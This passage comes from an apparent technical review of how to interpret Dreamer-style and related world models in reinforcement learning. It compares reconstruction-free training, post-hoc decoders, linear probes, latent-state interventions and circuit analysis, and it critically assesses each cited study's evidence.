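Hauri and Zenke say that Dreamer-CDP matches DreamerV3. This is fair for the Crafter score, where Dreamer-CDP's 1.7-point lead could easily be chance ($p = 0.10$). But Dreamer-CDP earned less total reward, and that difference is significant in a t-test on the published means and spreads ($p < 0.05$). The Crafter score favours rare achievements, so both results could come from an agent that occasionally gets further but is less reliable at ordinary tasks. The scores for DreamerV3 and DreamerPro came from earlier papers rather than new runs.

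Next-embedding prediction was not enough by itself. Without the KL terms, the Crafter score fell to 6.3%. Without reward gradients, it was 12.7%, so the reward helped shape the latent state, but most of the learning didn't depend on it. *New paper*, Zenke Lab's announcement of its own work, suggests that such models may generalise better in complex environments, but one benchmark with a fixed style of graphics can't test that.

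### Matching this frame or the next one

Two other agents from 2026 show that the timing of the target can matter more than whether it consists of pixels. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, trained the latent state to match the embedding of the current image. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, trained their agent, NE-Dreamer, to predict the embedding of the next image with a small transformer that reads the history of latent states and actions. Both used a loss called Barlow Twins:

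$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

$C_{ij}$ is the correlation, over a batch, between the $i$-th number computed from the latent states and the $j$-th number of the image embedding. The first sum encourages corresponding numbers to agree, and the second, weighted by $\alpha$, discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. The first sum also penalizes a constant latent state, because a constant correlates with nothing.

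R2-Dreamer was competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 control tasks and 50 tasks with a robot arm. It also trained faster, taking 4.4 hours for a million steps of a walking task, compared with 7.0 hours for the version of Dreamer built on the same code. It was clearly ahead on five tasks that Morihira and colleagues designed to have very small targets. In one, the Reacher arm's target is a third of its usual size, so reconstructing it badly adds little to a pixel loss.

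NE-Dreamer did about as well as DreamerV3 on the control tasks and much better on four DMLab tasks that require memory and navigation. R2-Dreamer, which also has no reconstruction loss, did much worse than NE-Dreamer on those four tasks too. When Bredis and colleagues kept the transformer but trained it to match the current embedding, nearly all of NE-Dreamer's advantage disappeared. The advantage therefore seems to come from predicting ahead rather than from dropping pixel reconstruction. A good test would be a version of DreamerV3 that uses the same transformer to reconstruct the next frame.

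### When the agent doesn't yet know its task

In all of these experiments the agent was learning a particular task, so the task's rewards could help determine what the latent state contained. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) instead let agents explore without a task, guided by intrinsic rewards such as the error of their own predictions or the novelty of what they saw. The agents had to use the resulting world models for a task only later. The researchers compared 24 intrinsic objectives. In some environments, they also compared DreamerV3's reconstruction loss, NE-Dreamer's prediction of the next embedding and R2-Dreamer's matching of the current one.

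Combining curiosity with reconstruction gave the best overall results. In a faster reimplementation of Crafter, an agent using the best world model learned through free exploration reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. One DreamerV3 agent first explored under Never Give Up, an objective that rewards both short-term and long-term novelty. After a further 500,000 steps with the task's rewards, it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch.

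There were exceptions. Agents that explored by seeking control over their surroundings did better in the Crafter-like game without reconstruction. R2-Dreamer also transferred well between walking tasks when its input was joint measurements instead of images. Keller and colleagues caution that the three versions differ in their extra networks and loss weights, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the losses.

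Still, the result supports keeping details that have no known use yet. Task reward did not shape any of the models during exploration, so the models without reconstruction lacked one of their usual training signals. Someone inspecting a model is in a similar position, since their questions often come after training.

### Decoders that can't change the model

MuDreamer and Dreamer-CDP both come with a post-hoc decoder. Because it can't make the world model store anything for its benefit, it is a cleaner test of content than Dreamer's usual decoder. If $s$ is the latent state, $D(s)$ the decoded image and $o$ the real one, the average squared error has two parts:

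$$\mathrm{E}\,\lVert o - D(s) \rVert^2 = \mathrm{E}\,\lVert o - \mathrm{E}[o \mid s] \rVert^2 + \mathrm{E}\,\lVert \mathrm{E}[o \mid s] - D(s) \rVert^2$$

$\mathrm{E}[o \mid s]$ is the average of all the images compatible with the latent state, and it is the best image any decoder could produce. The first part of the error therefore comes from information missing from the latent state, and the second from what the decoder failed to learn. Ordinary Dreamer training reduces both parts because it also changes the encoder to suit the decoder. A post-hoc decoder can reduce only the second. If it reconstructs a leg at the right angle in frames it wasn't trained on, the information about that angle entered the latent state for some reason other than the decoder's training.

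On the standard control tasks, MuDreamer's decoder reproduced the scene well. Burchi and Timofte gave the world model 5 frames and had it predict 59 more, with the agent's own policy choosing the actions. They judged the decoded predictions about as accurate as DreamerV3's. Lu and colleagues' Pong experiments showed that rollouts tend to look most convincing when the agent's own policy chooses the actions, so this is an easy test of the dynamics. The decoded frames are still good evidence that the latent state describes the body's changing poses, because the decoder could not draw them otherwise.

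When videos played in the background, MuDreamer, which was trained without reconstruction, produced better decoded images of the robot than DreamerV3. Its images showed the robot's body correctly, but the background was blurred or a single colour because MuDreamer's losses had left out that detail. DreamerV3 drew background details but lost the body.

Training $z$ more strongly to be predictable removed more detail from the scene. When Burchi and Timofte raised the weight of the representation loss from 0.05 to 0.1 or 0.2, the decoder sometimes drew the floor as a plain surface, and at 0.2 the robot's shadow could lose detail too. They call these details unnecessary, but the floor may matter, since Kim and colleagues' Cheetah Run agent improved once its reconstruction target included the ground.

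When MuDreamer collapsed without batch normalisation, the decoder could no longer reconstruct the images at all. This accidental control shows that the decoder wasn't producing its good pictures from its own weights alone.

Hauri and Zenke provide much less evidence. They print decoded frames from DreamerV3, Dreamer-CDP and a model trained with neither loss, using detached decoders for the last two. The third model is the right baseline because it shows how much a decoder can reconstruct when the latent state has had little useful training. But they give no reconstruction errors and don't discuss what the images keep or lose, so the frames are only illustrations. In Crafter, separate error measurements for the terrain, the creatures and the inventory would be most informative, since the inventory takes up little of the screen but an agent needs to know whether it has a pickaxe.

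To compare NE-Dreamer, DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, Bredis and colleagues froze each model's latent states and trained a post-hoc decoder on them. In the DMLab frames they show, NE-Dreamer keeps the important objects and the layout of the room throughout. In the other two, an object may appear in one frame and fade in the next, even though the scene hasn't changed. DreamerV3 did this even though it was trained to reconstruct these pixels, so a reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee that an object will be legible.

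These are a few selected frames, with no count of how often objects fade. They also provide little evidence about memory, because the encoder can take an object still in view from the current image, and a decoder never draws the room behind the agent. Testing whether NE-Dreamer remembers hidden rooms would require a map probe like the one Pasukonis and colleagues used in Memory Maze.

### Where a post-hoc decoder still misleads

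Burchi and Timofte write that MuDreamer's good reconstructions mean its state contains all the necessary information about the environment. The reconstructions are not enough to establish this, because a still image shows neither velocities nor anything off camera. The latent state also may not separately encode everything visible in the image, since the decoder can, for example, infer a shadow from the robot's pose.

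A post-hoc decoder trained on squared pixel error can leave out a small object that the latent state holds, just as Dreamer's own decoder can. Researchers can correct this by multiplying the object's weight in the decoder's loss, even by a thousand, without affecting the world model. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, had to choose their weight carefully because it changed what DreamerV3 learned.

Another problem with MuDreamer's decoder is that it trains while the world model is still changing, so some of its errors may only mean that it hasn't yet adjusted to the latest codes. Freezing the world model before training the decoder, as Bredis and colleagues did, avoids this and lets a researcher train several decoders of different sizes. If a larger decoder draws an object that a smaller one missed, the object was in the latent state.

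### Positions without pixels

Probes don't need a pixel loss. *LeWorldModel* reports probe results for LeWM, which learns without reconstruction or rewards. LeWM is trained to predict the next embedding and to keep its embeddings spread out in a Gaussian distribution, which prevents collapse. Each embedding has only 192 numbers.

The probes cover two manipulation tasks. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block around a flat surface. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube in three dimensions. The table gives the correlation between each probe's output and the true value. DINO-WM, the comparison in the last column, uses DINOv2, a frozen image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images.

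| Quantity | LeWM, linear probe | LeWM, nonlinear probe | DINO-WM, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: block position | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Cube: cube position | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Cube: cube's horizontal rotation | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.304 |
| Cube: gripper position | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Cube: gripper's horizontal rotation | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.917 |

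Probes can recover positions almost perfectly, and a linear probe is enough for most of this information. This is evidence against the idea that a model has to reconstruct pixels to keep track of where things are. However, the paper reports no control with an untrained model, so the probes may be accurate partly because any encoding of a simple scene easily preserves positions.

Probes recover rotation less consistently. The LeWM paper suggests that fine rotational information is hard to store in a compact latent space, since all three models tested failed on the cube. But the cube may be a bad test. If its sides all look alike, turning it by 90 degrees produces the same image with a different label, and no model could tell the two apart from one frame. The T-shaped block has no such symmetry, and its angle was easy to recover. A fairer probe for the cube would predict $\cos 4\theta$ and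 $\sin 4\theta$, which stay the same after a quarter turn.

Symmetry can't explain why LeWM's probe did poorly on the gripper's rotation, because DINO-WM's probe recovered it well from the same scenes. The images therefore contain the information, and LeWM either mostly lost it or stored it in a form the probe couldn't read. LeWM's post-hoc decoder also drew the gripper at the wrong angle. Because the probe and decoder have different weaknesses and both failed, a real gap in the latent state is much more likely than a fault in either one.

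DINO-WM represents each image with about 200 times as many tokens as LeWM and benefits from far more varied training data, and either could explain the difference. The missing reconstruction loss isn't necessarily the cause, because DINOv2 didn't learn by reconstructing pixels either.

LeWM also reports results with an added reconstruction loss. Success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%, which the paper takes as a sign that the loss makes the encoder store visual details that don't help with control. The results varied quite a lot between runs. The test measured only success, so it doesn't show whether reconstruction made any physical quantity easier to read.

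Another experiment hints at what LeWM ignores. The researchers made an object jump to a random place or suddenly change colour, and measured how far the next embedding was from the model's prediction. The jumps raised this error significantly in all three environments, but the colour changes did not. A small error doesn't prove that the colour is missing from the embedding, but someone using prediction errors to detect changes would notice a displaced object much more reliably than one that changed colour.

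### The price of dropping the picture

Dropping the reconstruction loss seems to make a world model only slightly harder to read for the things an agent has to predict or control. MuDreamer's decoder drew robots accurately, NE-Dreamer's kept objects that DreamerV3's lost, and LeWM's probes predicted positions with a correlation within a few per cent of perfect. Training no longer produces decoded frames as a by-product, but a researcher can still get them by training a decoder on recorded episodes after the model is finished. This needs far less computation than running a decoder throughout training, and it leaves the agent unchanged.

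The drawback is more serious for everything else in the scene. Once MuDreamer has reduced a street to a grey blur, no later decoder can recover a car that the latent state never stored. DreamerV3's training at least somewhat favours storing the car, because leaving it out increases the reconstruction loss. This effect is unreliable, as the missing balls and robot bodies show, but it applies to large objects that nobody thought to ask about during training.

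The best way to measure this drawback would be to train two Dreamer agents that differ only in whether they use the image loss, and run the same probes on both. Half the probes should test for information the task depends on, such as joint angles, and half for information it doesn't, such as the position of a passing object that never affects the reward. Existing results suggest that the two agents would score about equally on the task-relevant probes, and that the agent without reconstruction would do worse on the others.

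## What the agent uses of what can be decoded

A successful probe shows that a quantity can be recovered from the latent state, but not that it affects what the agent does. The state may contain the colour of a wall only because storing it lowered the reconstruction loss, and the actor's choices may not depend on it. In a safety inspection, finding an obstacle in a robot's latent state is therefore not enough to conclude that the robot will avoid it, because the probe tests only the world model.

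Finding out whether the agent uses the information takes an intervention: a researcher changes the quantity inside the state and watches what else changes.

### How an intervention works

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot policies that follow written instructions, calls a feature decodable if a probe can estimate it, and steerable if changing it inside the network changes the robot's actions as a real change in the world would. Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug. If the mug's height is steerable, increasing that height inside the network should make the arm reach higher, as if someone had raised the mug.

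A linear probe provides a direct way to write in a new value. If the probe estimates a quantity from the latent state $s$ as $\hat{y} = w^\top s + b$, the smallest change that moves the estimate to a chosen value $y^*$ is

$$s' = s + \frac{y^* - \hat{y}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The probe's output for $s'$ is always exactly $y^*$, so the same probe can't show whether the edit worked. That has to be judged by how the rest of the network responds to $s'$.

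If moving the latent state along a probe's direction leaves the actions unchanged, that shows only that this direction doesn't control the actor, which may still use the property the probe decodes. For example, two of the latent numbers might be copies of a ball's position, with the actor using only one of them. A probe that puts all its weight on the unused copy predicts the position perfectly, but moving the state along its direction doesn't affect the actions. A probe that weights both copies equally is just as accurate, and moving the state along its direction changes both copies, so the actor responds.

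Successful edits can also mislead, because a large enough push in any direction takes the state outside the range the actor was trained on, and its actions may then change for reasons unrelated to the ball. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard for recurrent models. The edit has to start the intended rollout, not just change an immediate output, and the result has to differ from what happens with no edit, a random edit or an edit aimed at the wrong target. The edit should also leave unrelated information unchanged.

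Several of Dreamer's networks take the latent state as input, and a quantity encoded in it may affect one of them but not another. So an edit to the latent state that moves the ball in the decoded frame doesn't show that the actor uses the ball's position. While the agent is acting, the next image can partly undo an edit. This can't happen in an imagined rollout, because the model receives no new images.

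Researchers can also intervene in training. In Memory Maze, Pasukonis and colleagues added a loss that made the latent state hold object positions, and the agent found more targets.

### Circuits and edits in DreamerV3

Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, studied how the agent stores memories and acts on them. They used a differentiable method to extract circuits, which are small subnetworks that can do a particular job alone. Methods of this kind generally give every weight a mask value between 0 and 1 and leave the weights unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts the mask values to preserve the behaviour, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards zero. Rounding then gives a binary mask, which deletes the weights marked 0 and keeps the rest.

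The extracted circuits retained full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. In a model with 17 million parameters, that would be about 27,000 weights, still too many to read one by one. The figure may also depend as much on the task as on the agent, since remembering a single cue takes very few parameters and remembering the layout of a large maze presumably takes more.

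This result shows that a tiny part of the network is enough for the behaviour. The full network may still produce the behaviour differently, because searching for the best mask is itself a form of training. Sobotka and colleagues found that applying the circuits as masks could improve models that had not finished training. They also found that the circuits emerge early, which would explain why the masks work on such models. But a mask that improves a model has also changed what it computes. Comparing the circuit with one of the same size from an untrained network would measure what the search contributes. Removing only the circuit from a trained network would show whether the behaviour depends on it.

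Sobotka and colleagues then used the circuits to guide edits to the trained model, and these edits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. This is better evidence of use than any probe score, because the edits changed what the agent did. However, the success rate counts only the intended changes, and an edit that also disrupted everything else the agent does would be weak evidence about a particular memory.

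Editing latent states has worked much less well. *RolloutFaith* (2026) tests eleven ways of editing DreamerV3's state in Crafter, including shifts along a probe's direction, shifts by the difference between two average states, and a nonlinear network. It scores each method on three measures in percentage points, one of which is the gain eight steps later. The average gains were all within about 0.3 points of zero. Of the 33 confidence intervals, 32 included zero and the other was entirely negative, and chance alone would produce one or two that exclude zero. The intervals leave out variation between training runs, but nothing in the results suggests that a few more runs would reveal a useful effect.

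These findings are compatible, because Sobotka and colleagues chose edits for their effect on behaviour, while several of the tools in *RolloutFaith* start from what a probe can decode. Finding a concept in DreamerV3's latent state doesn't mean that pushing the state in that concept's direction will control the model's predictions.

### An actor that forgot what its world model retained

Information can also remain readable after the behaviour that depended on it disappears. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained a DreamerV3 agent on four tasks in sequence in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent acted only in the current task, but it kept all its experience from the earlier tasks, and the world model continued to train on that experience.

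After the fourth task, the agent still did well on three of the four. On SimpleCrossing, where it has to reach a goal through gaps in walls, its average returns in the three runs were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, all below the pass mark of 0.6 that Nijjer had set.

To find out which component had failed, Nijjer ran recorded episodes through the world model and compared the rewards it predicted at two kinds of step:

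$$D = \text{mean predicted reward at successes} - \text{mean predicted reward at unrewarded steps}$$

The final $D$ for SimpleCrossing was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its value just after the agent had learned the task, so the reward predictor could still recognise success as well as before. It also worked on episodes from the failing actor, where $D$ was 0.87, compared with 0.90 on well-played ones, and it predicted no false rewards when the actor failed. The continue predictor still identified the ends of episodes almost perfectly. These results went against Nijjer's hypothesis, recorded beforehand, that the reward predictor would forget.

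The critic's average value for states from old tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.91, which Nijjer also counts as retained knowledge. This is doubtful, because a critic should estimate what the current actor will earn, and this actor earned about 0.37 on SimpleCrossing. If the average reflects that task, the critic greatly overestimated what the actor would earn. Nijjer separately lists an overoptimistic critic as one possible reason the actor had trouble relearning.

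The next experiment tested whether the world model still held enough information to restore the behaviour. Nijjer froze the world model and retrained only the policy, using imagined rollouts that started from stored SimpleCrossing episodes and no new steps in the real environment. With Dreamer's usual actor-critic training, none of the three runs recovered. One reached a return of 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, one never got above 0.57, and one collapsed to zero.

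Imitation worked in all three runs. In this version, the actor learned to copy the actions from the best quarter of imagined rollouts, ranked by the frozen model's predicted rewards and values. Its real returns rose from 0.38 to 0.85, from 0.66 to 0.92 and from 0.66 to 0.85. Since both methods used the same frozen model and starting states, missing information can't explain why the usual training failed. But two of the three runs began this test above the pass mark, so the actor had lost only part of its skill in those runs.

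Checking the actor's behaviour would have shown immediately that the agent could no longer do the task. Someone who inspected only the final world model might well have concluded that it still could, because the rewards and episode endings were intact there.

The study has only three runs per condition, one order of tasks and very simple environments. Repeating a run with the same seed could also give a qualitatively different result. If three of the six recovery runs would have succeeded whatever the method, all three would be in the imitation condition by chance one time in 20. Nijjer acknowledges that 5 to 10 runs would be more usual.

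The world model retained the information, but its latent codes drifted during later training, so output networks that Nijjer had frozen earlier became less accurate on them. A probe fitted halfway through training can fail at the end for the same reason, so researchers need to refit their probes whenever the model has trained further.

### Shifting the ball inside IRIS

Zhang's probing study of IRIS and DIAMOND also included an intervention. Neither model is an RSSM, so the results don't apply directly to Dreamer's $h$ and $z$, although the same experiment could be run on them.

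The table gives the $R^2$ of the best linear probe for each quantity.

| Quantity | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*: ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| *Breakout*: ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| *Breakout*: paddle | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| Pong: ball | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Nonlinear probes raised the score for the ball's horizontal position in *Breakout* to 0.91 for both models. In DIAMOND, the score depended heavily on the choice of layer. At one late layer, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one 0.91, so a linear probe alone would have failed to find the ball's position there.

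For the intervention, Zhang took IRIS's hidden state $h$ at one layer during *Breakout* and moved it a distance $\alpha$ along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Zhang measured how much the shift changed the model's predictions for the next image token, using the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball's position in both directions and for the paddle's position. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

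The correlation is weak evidence for that. For small shifts in almost any direction that affects the output, KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha^2$. Evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares, so a direction unrelated to the ball could easily produce the same correlation. Zhang reports no results for random directions to compare it with.

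The effect sizes are more informative but hard to compare. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, which Zhang reads as a sign that IRIS relies more on the paddle. But a shift of $\alpha$ changes the probe's estimate by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, and $\lVert w \rVert$ differs between probes, so the same $\alpha$ might move the paddle much farther than the ball. Both effects were tiny compared with that of replacing the token for the score and bricks, which gave a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens.

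A change in the predictions also doesn't show that the ball moved. A more convincing test would shift the ball's estimated position by a known number of pixels, decode the next frame, and check that the ball appears in the new place while the paddle and bricks stay where they were. The researcher would also have to record the agent's actions to learn whether it uses the ball's position. Zhang agrees that moving the state along a single direction is a coarse intervention.

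### Similar probe scores, different success

LeWorldModel (LeWM), which acts by planning, shows another way in which readable information can fail to produce good behaviour. Its planner chooses the action sequence whose final predicted latent state $\hat{z}_H$ is closest to the encoding $z_g$ of a goal image:

$$\text{cost} = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, trained several variants of LeWM on PushT, a block-pushing task. One was trained to predict the action that led from one latent state to the next. Another, DA-LeWM, was also trained to predict which action a demonstrator took on the way to a goal. The $R^2$ of linear probes for the physical state and the actions differed by at most 0.03 across the variants, while their success rates on the task differed by 43 percentage points.

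| Variant | Agreement between latent and real ranking | Success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| LeWM with action prediction | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.412 | 92.7% |

This is possible because a linear probe can rescale the latent numbers, while the planner's cost function uses them as they are. Suppose a model stores the block's position $x$ and an irrelevant quantity $y$ as the pair $(x, 10y)$, the goal is $(0, 0)$, and the cost is the squared distance to the goal. A probe recovers both $x$ and $y$ perfectly. A plan that puts the block exactly in place with $y = 1$ has a cost of 100, while a plan that leaves it 5 units away with $y = 0$ has a cost of 25, so the planner picks the plan that leaves the block in the wrong place.

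To measure this problem, Wang and colleagues ranked 64 random plans by latent cost and by real distance from the goal in the simulator. They calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders agree and 0 if they are unrelated. Action prediction raised the correlation from 0.280 to 0.420, so the training signal improved the geometry that the planner relies on.

But that explains only part of the gain. DA-LeWM succeeded far more often than the variant with action prediction alone, although its ranking agreement was slightly lower. Among the best plans at the end of the planner's search, agreement was close to zero for every variant. Much of the difference must come from something that neither the probes nor the rankings measured.

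The 43-point gap also comes from models trained for only one epoch (one pass through the data). After longer training, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, only 2.7 points above the published score for LeWM. Each variant was trained only once, so the spread between runs is unknown. The experiment is still a good counterexample to judging models by probe scores, but it mostly measures how quickly the models become useful.

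Dreamer should be less vulnerable to this failure because its actor is a trained network that can give each latent number its own weight. The actor still has to learn those weights from imagined rewards, and this can go wrong, as it did with Nijjer's actor.

Neither a clear decoded frame nor a high probe score shows that the planner will rank its options correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's latent rollout consistency (LRC), which tests the accuracy of predictions, doesn't show it either. *Mind the Gap* (2026) trains a post-hoc decoder on a version of LeWM that plans through intermediate waypoints. Frames decoded from the predicted waypoints kept the main geometry and the agent's position, so the paper treats a complete loss of visual information as an unlikely cause of the planner's failures.

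### Tools for interventions on Dreamer

Until recently, anyone who wanted to run such tests on a Dreamer model had to write most of the code themselves, because the standard tools are built for language models, which have no actions or imagined rollouts. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, an open-source toolkit that offers the same analyses for many kinds of world model. Each model needs an adapter that supplies a few basic operations, such as encoding an image and advancing the latent state. Adapters exist for PlaNet and DreamerV1, V2 and V3.

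The toolkit can record any named part of the state at any time step, or overwrite it. This allows activation patching, which copies part of the state from one run into another. Suppose an agent turns left when it has seen a red cue earlier and right when it has seen a blue one. A researcher saves the latent state from the red run, copies part of it into the blue run at the same time step, and measures the probability $m$ of turning left:

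$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{blue}}}{m_{\text{red}} - m_{\text{blue}}}$$

If the probability is 90% in the red run, 10% in the blue run and 70% after patching, the recovery is 0.75, so the copied part carries most of the cue's effect on the decision. Patching has an advantage over moving along a probe's direction because the inserted values come from a state the model produced. In an RSSM, it could also show whether the actor depends on the cue through $h$ or through $z$. But copying $h$ without $z$ can create a combination that never occurs in normal operation, so the experiment still needs a control that patches in states from an unrelated run.

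WorldModelLens can also replay a recorded trajectory with an edit and track how the edit changes the model's predicted future. This is close to what the stricter standard for recurrent models requires, if the researcher adds the random and wrong-target controls.

So far, Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated the toolkit only on I-JEPA, an image model with no actions or rewards. They ranked image patches by how much the network attended to them and by how much they affected its prediction, using a gradient-based measure for the second ranking. The two rankings agreed only weakly, which is a warning against reading attention maps as explanations. They describe the software as an alpha version and the analysis of full-scale Dreamer models as in progress. Some adapters rebuild an architecture instead of loading its published weights, so anyone planning to study a particular trained Dreamer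 should first check whether its adapter loads them.

Running the toolkit adds little time unless it records everything. On I-JEPA, attaching it without recording raised the time per step from 202.5 to 227.4 milliseconds, or 12%. Saving every activation raised it to 1,360.4 milliseconds. Continuously monitoring a few chosen quantities would therefore be practical, but complete recording would have to be reserved for offline analysis.

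The toolkit includes sparse autoencoders, which have become a common way to study language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal state $x$ as a long list of features $f$, most of which are zero at any moment. It minimises

$$\lVert x - W_d f \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

where $W_d$ turns the features back into the state and $\lambda$ sets the pressure to use few of them. The hope is that each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a door or a nearby enemy. Unlike a probe, the method doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand what to look for.

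No published study appears to apply sparse autoencoders to a trained RSSM. The recurrent part $h$ would be a more promising target than the sampled part $z$, which is already sparse in DreamerV2. Only 32 of the 1,024 class entries in $z$ are active at once, so a researcher could start by collecting the frames in which each entry is active. Researchers would still need to intervene on any feature found in either part to test whether the actor responds to it.
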